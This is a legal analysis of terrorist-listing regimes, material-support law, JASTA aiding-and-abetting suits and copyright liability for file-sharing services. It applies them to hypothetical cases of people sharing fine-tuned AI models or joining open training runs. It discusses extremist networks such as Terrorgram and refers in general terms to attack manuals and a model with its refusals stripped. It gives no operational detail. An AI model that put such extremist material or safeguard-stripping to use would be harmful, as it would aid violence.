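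The Secretary relies on a written record that may include press reports and secret intelligence. The group has 30 days after the listing is published to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The judges look only at the Secretary's record, parts of which the group never sees. Since 1999 they have declined to review the finding about national security. Anyone who knowingly gives a listed group material support commits a serious crime. Foreign members can lose the right to enter or stay in the country, though membership alone is not a crime.

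President George W. Bush created a separate list, of Specially Designated Global Terrorists, by executive order under IEEPA in September 2001. The Secretary of State can add foreign people or groups that have committed terrorism or pose a significant risk of committing it. The Treasury can add anyone, including Americans, who assists someone already listed, even if they took no part in violence. In December 2001 it listed the Holy Land Foundation, a charity in Texas, for supporting the Palestinian group Hamas. The record of evidence is again partly secret, but there is no 30-day deadline for going to court, and individuals can be listed as well as groups. A listing has the same effects as any other IEEPA sanction.

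The United Kingdom calls its version proscription. The Court of Appeal's *Ammori v SSHD* (2026) sets out how it works under the Terrorism Act 2000. The Home Secretary may ban an organization that they believe is "concerned in terrorism", meaning it commits, prepares for, promotes or encourages terrorism or is otherwise involved in it. Terrorism includes serious violence and serious damage to property, but the act must be meant both to influence the government or intimidate the public and to advance a cause, such as a political or racial one. The Home Secretary also considers whether a ban is proportionate, normally on advice from police and intelligence analysts. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the order.

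The group gets no hearing before the ban. Afterwards it can ask the Home Secretary to lift the ban and, if refused, appeal to a special commission. Belonging to a banned group, or inviting support for it, carries up to 14 years in prison. Publicly displaying an article that arouses reasonable suspicion of support carries up to six months. British law, unlike the 1996 US statute, does not require the group to be foreign.

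### What makes a network an organization

The legal definitions are loose. In the Terrorism Act, an organization "includes any association or combination of persons". The US order of 2001 covers any "group, or subgroup". The 1996 statute does not define "organization", though a neighboring part of immigration law refers to two or more individuals, "whether organized or not". A government therefore does not have to prove that a network has a leader, a membership roll or a bank account.

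In practice, officials look for a common name, a common purpose and acts they can attribute to the group. The best recent discussion is in the litigation over Palestine Action, a British group that damaged the property of arms companies. Its co-founder Huda Ammori told the courts so little about its structure that the High Court called its membership and organization "largely unexplained". The judges still inferred a structure from the group's "Underground Manual", which advised readers to form cells of trusted people, pick targets and avoid detection. They also thought it unlikely that a group committed to direct action would do nothing to guide that action.

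The Court of Appeal reasoned that a terrorist organization needs a secret side to carry out attacks and a public side to claim and explain them. On this view, a government can list an organization whose cells are secret, because the public side supplies an identity to ban. The Informal Anarchist Federation, which began in Italy and was listed by the United States in November 2025, is close to the limit of how loose a listed organization can be. Small groups that have never met can adopt its name when they claim an attack, so it is permissionless in much the same sense as a blockchain network. Because the organization requirement is so easy to meet, most of the protection for a loose community has to come from the requirement of terrorism.

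### Terrorgram and other loose networks

The Terrorgram Collective grew out of neo-Nazi channels on the messaging app Telegram around 2019. A small circle of administrators wrote and edited manuals on attacking power stations and minorities, and celebrated mass killers as "saints". They left readers to act on their own. A teenager who shot two people dead outside a gay bar in Bratislava in October 2022 thanked the collective in his manifesto.

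In April 2024, Britain became the first country to ban Terrorgram. That September, US authorities arrested two alleged leaders, Dallas Humber in California and Matthew Allison in Idaho. The charges included soliciting hate crimes, soliciting the murder of federal officials and conspiring to provide material support to terrorists. According to prosecutors, the two had taken over in 2022 after an earlier leader was arrested. On January 13, 2025, the State Department listed the collective as a Specially Designated Global Terrorist, along with three leaders in Brazil, Croatia and South Africa. The department cited the Bratislava shooting, a planned attack on power facilities in New Jersey and a knife attack at a mosque in Turkey.

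Any decline in the network is hard to credit to the US listing, because the arrests came four months earlier under ordinary criminal law and Telegram had already removed channels that used the name. Outsiders also cannot count Terrorgram's users before and after the listing, as researchers did for Tornado Cash, because private chats leave no public record like Ethereum's. Removing the administrators can stop new editions of the manuals and end the coordination, but anyone who saved the old editions can still pass them on.

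Canada listed Terrorgram in December 2025 together with 764, an online network whose members coerce children into sexual exploitation and self-harm. A Texas teenager started 764 in 2021, and many of its members are American, so it fits awkwardly on a list of foreign organizations. US authorities arrested two of its alleged leaders in April 2025 and charged them with running a child exploitation enterprise, an offense that requires neither a listing nor a political motive.

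The campaign against antifa shows most clearly how much US listing depends on a foreign connection. Many separate anti-fascist groups and individuals use the label "antifa". In September 2025 President Trump signed an order calling antifa a "domestic terrorist organization", but no statute attaches penalties to that phrase. Congress has never created a domestic counterpart to the foreign list, and one that punished Americans for associating with a political group would face a serious First Amendment challenge. In November the State Department put four European groups on both lists: Antifa Ost in Germany, the Informal Anarchist Federation and two Greek groups. These listings cover an American who sends money to Antifa Ost, but not one who merely calls himself antifa. The Treasury's listing of Autistici/Inventati in August 2026 extended the campaign from militants to a service provider.

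### The ban on Palestine Action

Palestine Action was a less obvious candidate for listing than Terrorgram. It had carried out 385 actions over five years, and officials assessed three of them as terrorism, all for serious damage to property. One was a raid on a Thales arms factory in Glasgow in 2022 that cost over a million pounds. Officials knew of no earlier ban based on property damage.

As with other loose networks, the government's case rested on the limits of prosecuting individuals. Counter-terrorism police said they could prosecute individual activists, but that such charges missed "the network as a whole including its leadership, membership, influence and funding". They said a ban would also let them disrupt recruitment and funding. They counted 158 actions since August 2024, 28 of which caused significant damage, and analysts expected the campaign to escalate. Yvette Cooper, then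 Home Secretary, had accepted the recommendation for a ban in May 2025 but asked for more information. On June 20, activists damaged two military aircraft at the Brize Norton air base, and she confirmed the decision that day. The ban took effect on July 5.

The ban on Palestine Action led to arrests on a scale that British terrorism law had never seen. The Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2026) counts 2,779 arrests for supporting the group by the end of 2025, out of 3,034 terrorism-related arrests that year. The average age of those arrested for supporting it was 59. By early February 2026, prosecutors had charged 412 of them, about 15%, 404 with the display offense and only eight with the more serious offense of inviting support. The typical sign read "I oppose genocide. I support Palestine Action."

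Arrests linked to the Palestine Action ban almost stopped in early 2026 and then resumed. The total had reached 2,819 by the end of March, according to police figures in The National (2026). Novara Media's *UK Terrorism Arrests up 1,553% Since Palestine Action Ban* (2026) reports that the next official release recorded 3,867 terrorism arrests of all kinds in the year to June, 94% of them linked to the ban. That implies roughly 3,600 arrests over the ban's first year, about 800 of them between April and June.

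The penalties did not deter public support, although officials had predicted that they would "deter rather than embolden individuals". Campaigners organized mass sign-holding to make the ban unworkable. These figures do not show whether the ban hindered the covert cells, because they cover people whom police arrested mainly for showing support, not those suspected of sabotage.

In February 2026 three High Court judges ruled the ban on Palestine Action unlawful. *Proscription, Proportion, and Palestine Action* (Keenan and Smith, 2026) explains that the Home Secretary had departed from her own published policy by counting the convenience of extra police powers as a reason for the ban, when that reason would apply to any group. The judges also found that the group's terrorist acts had not reached a level that justified so large an interference with free expression and assembly. But they suspended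 their order while the government appealed, so the ban stayed in force.

Five judges of the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on June 15. They held that the policy did not restrict what the Home Secretary could consider, and that the whole campaign counted, not only the three terrorist incidents. Ammori had proposed injunctions, asset freezes and ordinary prosecutions as milder measures. The judges answered that prosecutions mostly come after the crime and leave the organization intact, and that the offenses created by a ban are easier to prove. Those offenses are also easy to prove against a retired person holding a placard, not only against a saboteur.

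The judges accepted that the ban would have a "chilling effect" on many law-abiding people who feared that pro-Palestinian views might be mistaken for support for the group. They gave more weight to the future threat and the Home Secretary's judgment of it, though they acknowledged that the decision "may have been borderline". The legal commentator Green, in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, objects that ministers now have broad powers under an already broad law. Amnesty International UK called the mass arrests "the state criminalising dissent".

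Ammori appealed again. The Supreme Court heard the case on November 4 and 5, 2026, and reserved its judgment, as The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reports. The government argued that serious property damage can be terrorism without violence or intent to endanger life. If the court finds that the ban was unlawful from the start, the charges for holding signs lapse, according to Keenan and Smith. More than 700 cases were already before the criminal courts in June.

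### Model sharers and training participants

Neither test case, as it stands, meets a terrorism criterion. Training or fine-tuning a model is not an attack, even if the resulting model would be dangerous in other people's hands. British law also requires the person to be advancing a cause and aiming to influence the government or intimidate the public, so it does not cover someone who removes a model's safeguards for amusement or donations. The users of a sharing site might loosely form a "combination of persons", but exchanging models does not give them a common terrorist purpose.

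The shared fine-tune case would change if the poster belonged to a circle that released the model under its own name, trained it on sabotage manuals and urged users to attack power stations. The circle would then resemble Terrorgram, except that it would be distributing a chatbot instead of a document. The Home Secretary could find that the circle prepares for or encourages terrorism. If the circle were foreign, the State Department could probably list it too, or list the poster alone as a Specially Designated Global Terrorist. Proof would have to come mainly from messages and public statements, because weights reveal little about why someone made them.

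Even then, the ban would apply to the circle, not the files. Keeping a copy would not make someone a member, although a model full of attack instructions might fall under a separate British offense of holding information useful to terrorists. The danger to the wider community comes from the rules on expression. The Court of Appeal distinguished support for a group's goals, which stays legal, from support for the group itself. A user who praises the circle while posting a copy of its model could be supporting the group itself, and cautious hosts would probably delete harmless variants and researchers' copies as well.

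In the open training-run case, the startup is plainly an organization, and in the harder version the voting token holders might be one too. But a listing also requires terrorism, and an official's prediction that strangers will misuse the finished model does not show that its builders commit, plan or encourage attacks. That would change if the coordinator trained the model for a terrorist group or advertised it as a weapon for a political campaign.

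The startup is more likely to be listed for helping a listed group. If such a group earned tokens from the run, and the startup learned this and kept paying it, the Treasury could list the startup for its support without showing that anyone there favors violence, much as it did with Autistici/Inventati. The Treasury could do this even if the startup were American, although IEEPA would still require a foreign interest in the startup's property. If an American startup had no dealings with a listed party, neither US list would fit, and prosecutors would have to rely on ordinary criminal law.

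Britain could ban the startup wherever it was based, if it met the terrorism test. The network's funds would then become "terrorist property", and holding or managing them for the network would be a crime. Members would risk 14 years in prison. But the Terrorism Act was not written for a network that anyone can join with a wallet, and it is unclear whether holding a voting token or leaving a machine connected would count as belonging. The Act gives a defense to people who joined before a ban and took no part afterwards. A participant could switch off the machine in time to use this defense, but might still hold the token.

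## Material-support crimes and civil claims for aiding terrorism

A terrorist listing also affects people who never join the group. In the United States, knowingly supporting a listed Foreign Terrorist Organization is a crime even if the help is peaceful, and Americans whom the group injures can sue its helpers. Helping with particular terrorist acts is a separate crime, whether or not a listed group takes part. These laws can apply to someone who adapts an AI model for terrorists, but they are poorly suited to someone who publishes a model that terrorists later download.

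### The two crimes

Section 2339A of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, enacted in 1994, punishes help with any of several dozen crimes, including attacks with biological or chemical weapons and the destruction of power facilities. Section 2339B, *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*, was enacted in 1996 and punishes help to a listed organization, whatever the help is for.

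| | Section 2339A | Section 2339B |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | Anyone, including a lone attacker | A listed Foreign Terrorist Organization |
| What the helper must know | That the help is for preparing or committing one of the named crimes (intending this is also enough) | That the organization is on the list, or that it engages in terrorism |
| Longest sentence | 15 years, or life if someone dies | 20 years, or life if someone dies |

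Both sections define material support as "any property, tangible or intangible, or service". The examples in the statute include money, weapons, lodging and communications equipment. Training counts if it teaches a specific skill rather than general knowledge. Expert advice counts if it draws on scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge. Support can also mean providing "personnel", including oneself. Under section 2339B, this counts only if those people work under the group's direction or control or help to run it. Someone who acts "entirely independently" to advance the group's goals does not count as its personnel.

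The definition of material support excludes only medicine and religious materials, so it covers food, tents and water filters. An earlier version also exempted humanitarian assistance to people not directly involved in violence, but Congress removed that exemption in 1996. Under section 2339B, the Secretary of State, with the Attorney General's agreement, can approve training, advice or personnel for a terrorist group in advance, but not if the group may use them for terrorist activity.

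Attempts are crimes too, so a person can be guilty of sending help that never arrives, or of offering it to an undercover agent posing as a member. A foreigner who helps a listed group abroad can face trial if they later enter the United States. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop someone who is about to violate section 2339B. Banks that discover a listed group's money must hold and report it, or face a fine of $50,000 or twice the amount, whichever is greater.

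Section 2339B covers only groups on the 1996 list. Terrorgram is on the sanctions list instead, so an American who helps it violates sanctions law but not section 2339B. Prosecutors had to use section 2339A for the material-support charge against its alleged leaders.

### Teaching peaceful methods to a listed group

In 1998 the Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights group, joined five other organizations and two US citizens in challenging section 2339B. They wanted to help the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which was fighting the Turkish state, and the Tamil Tigers, who were fighting the Sri Lankan state. The State Department had listed both as foreign terrorist organizations in 1997. According to *United States of America, Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a teaching page from the International Committee of the Red Cross with long extracts from the ruling, the plaintiffs planned to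 teach PKK members to settle disputes peacefully through international law and to petition the United Nations for relief. They also wanted to campaign for Kurds and Tamils. Lower courts found parts of the statute too vague to apply to the plaintiffs, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 2010 by six votes to three.

The majority did not doubt that the plaintiffs had peaceful aims, but it held that the crime requires knowledge about the organization, not a wish to further its violence. It agreed with Congress's finding that terrorist groups are "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution helps that conduct. It reasoned that peaceful help frees other resources for violence, offends allies such as Turkey, and makes a group look legitimate, so the group can recruit and raise money more easily. It also said that the PKK might open negotiations only to buy time for new attacks, and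 that relief from the United Nations might include money that the PKK could divert.

The ruling still allows independent advocacy. An American may argue in public that the PKK's cause is just, and may even join the group, as long as they do not work for it. Speech becomes a crime when the speaker coordinates it with the group or follows its direction. Teaching a class for PKK members is therefore a crime, because the teacher has to arrange it with the group.

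Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that a group cannot turn a lesson in petitioning the United Nations into weapons as it can money, and that the government had offered no evidence otherwise. He saw "no natural stopping place" to the argument about legitimacy, since independent praise also makes a group look legitimate. The dissenters would have allowed a conviction for speech only if the speaker knew or intended that it would help the group's terrorist acts. But Breyer named "computer training", along with money and food, as help that a group can easily redirect. Even under the dissent's reasoning, someone who teaches a listed group to run or fine-tune AI models would therefore have little protection.

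### Prosecutions, aid work and the government's reply

Between 2001 and June 2010, the Justice Department charged about 150 people with material support and convicted about half of them, according to The Washington Times (2010). The department said several of these cases involved the kind of training at issue in *Holder*. The figures do not show how many of the defendants had planned violence themselves.

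A few prosecutions concerned people who worked mainly with words. Lynne Stewart, a New York defense lawyer, passed messages from an imprisoned client, the militant cleric Omar Abdel Rahman, to followers in Egypt. In 2005, a jury convicted her and the Arabic translator who had worked with her. The Center for Constitutional Rights, which represented the plaintiffs in *Holder*, lists Stewart's case among those in which the defense said prosecutors used vague material-support charges because they lacked evidence for more serious ones.

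Tarek Mehanna, a Massachusetts pharmacist, was sentenced to 17 and a half years in prison in 2012. Prosecutors relied on his translations of jihadist texts and his trip to Yemen in search of a training camp. An appeals court upheld the conviction because of the trip, without deciding whether the translations would have been enough on their own. The ruling left translators unsure how much contact with a group makes their work a crime.

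David Cole (2013), a lawyer for the plaintiffs in *Holder*, argues that the Court retreated from earlier rulings that protected speech and association even when they might further violence. The legal scholar Owen Fiss (2012) goes further and fears that people could be prosecuted for saying in an American forum that a listed group has a just cause. The ruling does not allow such a prosecution if the speaker acts independently of the group. Cole's objection is stronger, because journalists, mediators and human rights trainers have to talk to such groups to do their work.

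Armed groups often control the places where people most need aid. A charity that pays a listed militia for passage, or trains the militia's officials to run a food program, risks prosecution even if it opposes the militia's goals. The material-support laws also make banks cautious about serving charities. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American association of aid and peacebuilding groups, about two-thirds of US nonprofits working abroad reported trouble with banks, most often delayed transfers. Sanctions and money-laundering rules also make banks cautious, so the survey does not show how much of this trouble comes from the material-support laws.

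The government replies that armed groups exploit well-meant help. The majority in *Holder* cited a Kurdish refugee camp in northern Iraq that the United Nations had to close after the PKK took it over. The camp is good evidence that groups divert food and shelter, but much weaker evidence that they would exploit lessons in international law. The government can also point to the exemption for medicine, the Secretary of State's power to approve some help in advance, and a clause that forbids reading section 2339B to abridge First Amendment rights. But an organization that needs advance approval has to wait for officials to decide, and the approval does not cover money or goods.

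### Suing those who helped

Since 1990, US nationals injured by international terrorism have been able to sue for three times their losses without waiting for a prosecutor to act. The original law did not mention people who helped the attackers, and several courts refused to read liability for them into it. Congress added that liability in 2016 with the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act (JASTA). The act covers anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance", provided that a listed Foreign Terrorist Organization committed, planned or authorized the attack. Congress named a 1983 ruling, *Halberstam v. Welch*, as the model. That ruling held a burglar's partner, who had kept the accounts for his stolen goods, liable for a murder he committed during a break-in.

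The Supreme Court interpreted JASTA in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman from the Islamic State (ISIS) had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, alleging that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, did too little to stop it, and recommended its videos to likely sympathizers. All nine justices rejected the claim. As Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains, they required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The platforms had treated ISIS like any other user, and their algorithms sorted its videos like any other content. The Court observed that terrorists also use cell phones and email. It added that a defendant must have helped with the attack itself, rather than given general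 help to the group.

*Taamneh* is hard to reconcile with *Holder*. In *Holder*, the Court assumed that any help to a terrorist group helps its violence, but in *Taamneh* it required a link to a particular attack and did not mention *Holder*. The blog calls this a "sharp contrast". A company could therefore win a civil case and still, in principle, be guilty under section 2339B, which has no exception for services open to everyone. Civil-liberties groups had wanted a narrow reading of JASTA. The Knight Institute and others warned in a brief supporting Twitter that a broad reading would lead platforms to delete lawful speech. Tomaszewski, writing for the Charity & Security Network, finds the ruling somewhat reassuring for aid and peacebuilding groups as well.

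Appeals courts have since had to decide how closely a defendant must be involved. In *Ashley v. Deutsche Bank* (2025), US service members and civilians accused three global banks of indirectly funding attacks in Afghanistan. According to the law firm Freshfields, they alleged that the banks had handled transactions for money launderers and tax fraudsters whose profits reached terrorists. JURIST's *US federal court upholds dismissal of terror victims’ claims against global banks* (2025) reports that the appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of the case because the plaintiffs had not shown "conscious and culpable participation".

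Six months later, in *Atchley v. AstraZeneca UK Limited*, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., let a claim proceed against large drug and medical-equipment companies. Judge Cornelia Pillard (2026) had to assume at that stage that the complaint was true. It alleged that a militia called Jaysh al-Mahdi had taken control of Iraq's health ministry, and that the companies paid its people bribes of typically 20% of a contract's value. The companies also allegedly delivered extra, unrecorded batches of drugs that the militia could sell on the black market, and their agents allegedly signed contracts in a building where armed fighters walked the halls under "Death to America" slogans. Pillard distinguished the case from *Taamneh* because the companies had allegedly given the militia something unusual and unlawful that ordinary customers did not get. The less direct the link between the help and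 an attack, the more clearly a plaintiff must show that the helper was to blame.

In AstraZeneca's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), a request for Supreme Court review filed in August, the companies counter that they supplied a US-backed ministry at the US government's request, and that nobody has tied their goods to a specific attack. The Charity & Security Network supported them in the appeals court, presumably because aid groups also deal with ministries that militants have infiltrated.

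Suits against Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, are closer to the AI cases because they too concern a service open to millions of people. Fisch, Junck and colleagues (2026), in *Litigation Under the Antiterrorism Act*, report two dismissals in March 2026. A court in New York dismissed one suit because the plaintiffs had shown no definable link between the exchange and particular attacks, and a court in Alabama dismissed the other because the complaint was badly drafted. The plaintiffs in both cases could try again.

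The most detailed ruling came in May from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Atzili v. Islamic Republic of Iran*. Victims of the October 7, 2023 attacks on Israel alleged that Binance had received reports of transactions linked to Hamas as early as 2019. When a contractor flagged accounts tied to ISIS and Hamas in 2020, a senior manager allegedly told staff to check whether the customers were VIPs and, if so, to close their accounts but let them take their money. The judge held that this was not enough, because Binance favored its VIPs for their trading volume and not for any link to Hamas. The plaintiffs also could not connect any particular Binance transaction to the attacks. In 2025 a New York judge let a similar suit proceed on more specific allegations, including thousands of transactions by Hamas and another group over three years, but in April 2026 the court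 allowed Binance to challenge it again.

In 2023 Binance agreed to pay the government more than $4.3 billion for failures that included weak controls against money laundering. The government could enforce a specific duty to check customers without linking anyone to an attack, but victims who rely on general rules about aiding a wrong must show such a link.

### Publishing a model and tuning one to order

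In the shared fine-tune case, suppose one of the thousands of people who download the model belongs to a listed group. The model would probably count as support under section 2339B, since the definition includes intangible property. It is less clear whether offering it to everyone counts as providing it *to* the group. Even if it does, a prosecutor would usually be unable to prove the required knowledge, because the poster did not know who was downloading the model.

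The poster faces more legal risk if a journalist later tells them that the group is using the model. A prosecutor could argue that, from then on, the poster knowingly supplies the group by leaving the file online. The poster would answer that the group gets only what everyone gets, and that the two have never been in contact. *Taamneh* supports that answer in a civil case but does not control a criminal one. The rule in *Holder* on independent advocacy would help only if a court treated the weights as speech. The risk would be much greater if the poster answered the group's technical questions or fixed a fault at its request, because that is a service to a known recipient.

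Now suppose that the group's media office asks the same person for a version that translates its leaflets. The person knows the group's name and its record of attacks, and agrees. This meets every element of section 2339B, because the work is a service that draws on technical expertise and goes directly to the organization. It is no defense that the person worked for free or that the leaflets are about clean water, because under *Holder* the group can spend the time it saves on violence. If the model turned out to be useless, the work would still be an attempt. If the group hid its identity and the person had no suspicion, there would be no crime under this section.

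Section 2339A, by contrast, does not require a listed group, so it could cover a purely American circle that neither terrorist list fits. The poster must have known or intended that someone would use the model for one of the named crimes. Suspecting that a stranger might misuse it is probably too vague to meet this test. A poster who strips out a model's refusals and then recommends it in a chat where people are planning to attack a power station has the required intent, even if the file is also public.

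Victims could sue under JASTA only if a listed group was behind the attack. Their claim would be weak against the publisher, whose role resembles Twitter's, and much stronger against the person who did custom work. They would still need to connect that work to the attack, which is easier for a model tuned to find targets than for one that translates leaflets. The statute covers injury to property or business as well as physical harm. Fisch and colleagues describe a suit filed in April 2026 that rests entirely on missile damage to a cargo ship, and a company that lost data to a listed group's hackers might bring a similar claim if the hack qualified as terrorism. Few hobbyists could pay the damages, so lawyers would look to the sharing site or the payment company, which could cite *Taamneh* and *Atzili* in their defense.

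In 2025 the Trump administration added several Latin American drug cartels to the list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations. A developer who tunes a model to write convincing scam messages for a known cartel now risks a material-support charge as well as a fraud charge.

### What a compute contributor would have to know

In the open training-run case, contributors supply computing to a startup, so a prosecutor must first show how any of it reaches a listed group. This is simplest if the group ordered the run and the startup is a front. A contributor who knows this commits the crime by providing a service to the group, even if the model is harmless, but a contributor who believes the startup is independent does not commit it.

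If the group is instead one of the participants, the startup faces more legal risk than the other contributors. Tokens are property, and section 2339B has no exception for fair payment for work. The startup would commit the crime if it kept paying an ID after learning that the ID belonged to the group, which it could not learn from the ID alone. The crime requires knowledge, unlike sanctions law, under which a company can owe a civil penalty for an innocent mistake. But courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. If the startup strongly suspected the truth and told its staff not to open a report from a blockchain-tracing firm, it could not defend itself by saying it never read the report.

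Other contributors don't pay the group, but their work improves every participant's copy of the model. Suppose a contributor keeps working after learning that one of the other twenty participants is a listed group. A prosecutor could argue that the contributor now knowingly gives the group a better model several times an hour. The defense would be the same as the publisher's, that everyone in the run receives the same thing, but it is less persuasive with twenty participants than with thousands. The case against a contributor who only expects terrorists to download the finished weights one day would be much weaker.

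The Attorney General's power to seek an injunction matters more here than in the shared fine-tune case, because a court can still stop the payments and updates while the run lasts. The Attorney General would have to base the request on support for a listed group, since Section 2339A has no injunction clause. Neither Section 2339A nor Section 2339B covers a run merely because it may produce a dangerous model.

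## Copyright liability of file-sharing software and internet services

In the early 2000s, music companies and film studios sued a series of file-sharing services, while engineers designed increasingly decentralized ones. The lawsuits tested whether a company could avoid liability for its users' infringement by building a network that it could neither monitor nor shut down. Decentralization protected companies against claims based on knowledge or control, but not when evidence showed that they wanted their users to infringe. In March 2026, the US Supreme Court made that kind of intent essential to one of the two main copyright claims against intermediaries.

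### Direct, contributory and vicarious infringement

A copyright gives its owner the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute a work. Anyone who does so without permission, and without a defense such as fair use, infringes directly, even if they do not know that the work is protected. A court can award $750 to $30,000 per work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

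The Copyright Act does not mention liability for other people's infringement, but US courts have long recognized two kinds. Contributory infringement concerns those who help or encourage the infringer. For decades, lower courts applied it to anyone who knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. Vicarious infringement concerns those who profit directly from an infringement and have the right and ability to stop it, whether or not they know about it. For example, a concert hall owner can be vicariously liable when a band plays songs without permission. Both kinds require a direct infringer, so a company is not liable under either if none of its users has infringed.

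Makers of general-purpose products have had a defense to claims of contributory copyright infringement since 1984. Film studios had sued Sony because buyers of its Betamax video recorder taped television programs. Most owners taped a program once to watch it later, which the Supreme Court considered fair use. Sony knew that some owners would infringe, but the Court refused to treat that knowledge as wrongful intent. It held that selling a product is not contributory infringement if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Court borrowed this rule from patent law, under which the seller of an ordinary part is not liable merely because some buyers put it into an infringing machine.

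### Napster's central index

Napster let people copy songs from one another's computers without the songs passing through the company's servers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described the system in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001). A user registered, put songs in a folder and logged in, and Napster's software sent the file names to a central index on the company's servers. When someone searched for a song, Napster's server checked the index and supplied the internet address of a computer that had it. The two computers then transferred the song directly.

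As many as 87% of the files on Napster may have been copyrighted. Napster relied on the Betamax rule, and the judges agreed that its system was capable of lawful use and that an operator is not liable merely because its network's structure allows infringement. But Napster knew about particular infringing songs. The record companies' trade association had reported more than 12,000 infringing files, and some of the songs were still available, although Napster could have blocked the people who supplied them. A document by co-founder Sean Parker mentioned the need to remain ignorant of users' real names "since they are exchanging pirated music". The judges concluded that the record companies would probably prove contributory infringement.

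The judges reached the same conclusion on vicarious infringement, to which the Betamax rule does not apply. Napster had reserved the right to close any account for any reason, and its future income depended on attracting more users with free music. It could not examine the songs themselves, so the judges limited its policing duty to file names. This duty was still substantial, because a song that Napster could not find by name would be just as hard for its users to find.

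### Grokster's software without an index

Two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, offered Napster's users much the same service without a central index. According to Justice David Souter's 2005 opinion in *MGM v. Grokster*, Grokster's software sent each search to a "supernode", a user's computer that the software had selected to keep a temporary index for other computers connected to it. Some versions of the network behind StreamCast's program, Morpheus, had no supernodes, and computers passed each request from one to the next. Neither company ran a server that handled the searches or the files, so neither could tell who was copying what. They did know that users were widely sharing copyrighted files. A statistician hired by the right holders found that nearly 90% of the files on Grokster's network were copyrighted, and the right holders had notified the two companies of 8 million copyrighted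 files.

At first this design worked as a legal defense. The Ninth Circuit ruled for both companies because they did not know of specific infringements at a time when they could have prevented them, and could not supervise their users. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was the first time a court had shielded file-sharing software companies in a music piracy case.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Souter explained that the Betamax rule stops a court from inferring intent from the product alone, but does not require it to ignore other evidence of intent. Under the inducement rule, anyone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that results, even if the product also has lawful uses. Knowing that customers infringe is not enough for liability, and neither is ordinary business such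 as giving them technical support or updates.

The evidence against the two companies was unusually strong. StreamCast had planned to capture Napster's users if a court shut Napster down, and its chief technology officer wrote that the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because this would bring publicity. Justice Souter called the unlawful objective "unmistakable", but the Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding liability.

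### BitTorrent's separate parts

BitTorrent, released in 2001, split Napster's work among operators who were often unconnected. Judge Marsha Berzon (2013) describes the parts in *Columbia Pictures Industries v. Fung*. A person who wants to share a film creates a small "torrent" file, which doesn't contain the film but lists the film's size, a digital fingerprint for checking copies, and the address of one or more trackers. A tracker is a server that lists the computers that have the film. Torrent sites collect torrent files and make them searchable. The user's program downloads the film in small pieces from many computers at once and uploads the pieces it already has to others.

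Torrent sites and trackers do not store the films that users share, and each can be replaced. In 2008 Gary Fung, a Canadian who ran several torrent sites, counted more than 400 torrent sites and close to 2,000 trackers. Users downloaded the torrent for *Casino Royale* 50,000 times from one of his sites, Torrentbox, but its tracker registered about 1.5 million downloads of the film, so most users had found the torrent somewhere else. If a tracker went offline, the user's program tried the next one listed in the torrent. BitTorrent can also work without trackers, using a directory that users' computers maintain together.

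The film studios sued Fung, who argued that he could not have induced infringement because he had distributed no "device". He had not written BitTorrent or supplied the program that downloaded the films. A three-judge panel disagreed. Judge Berzon reasoned that a copy shop that advertises its willingness to make copies of protected works is liable even if someone else owns the machines. Fung's largest site, isoHunt, also added backup trackers to the torrents it received, which made downloads more reliable. The studios' expert estimated that 90% to 96% of the material available through Fung's sites was infringing or very probably infringing.

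Platzer and Lundy (2013), of the studios' law firm, describe the ruling as the first by an appeals court to uphold liability under the *Grokster* standard. Fung settled later that year for $110 million and closed his sites, according to Harvard's JOLT Digest, which ranks isoHunt as the fourth most popular site of its kind. Torrent sites copied from one another, so their collections largely overlapped, and the network still worked after Fung's sites closed. BitTorrent, Inc., which maintained the protocol, was not a defendant.

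### Cox v. Sony

An internet provider is further removed from the infringement than any of these services, but it is easy to find and can afford to pay damages. The Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) concerned Cox, a provider with about 6 million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor, which used software to trace illegal uploads and downloads to internet addresses and sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement over roughly two years. Cox could match an address to an account but not to a person, because everyone in a household, coffee shop or college dormitory may share one address.

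Cox warned a subscriber after the second notice, suspended service after further notices, and could terminate service after 13. It terminated only 32 subscribers this way, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also quoted Cox employees who wanted to ignore the notices and protect the company's income. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement that MarkMonitor identified.

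In 2019 a jury found Cox liable for contributory and vicarious infringement of 10,017 works. It awarded $1 billion, or almost $100,000 per work (Stohr, 2026, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*). An appeals court rejected the vicarious claim because Cox charged the same flat fee whatever its subscribers did online, and so did not profit directly from their infringement. It threw out the damages but upheld contributory liability, reasoning that Cox had supplied a service to people it knew would infringe.

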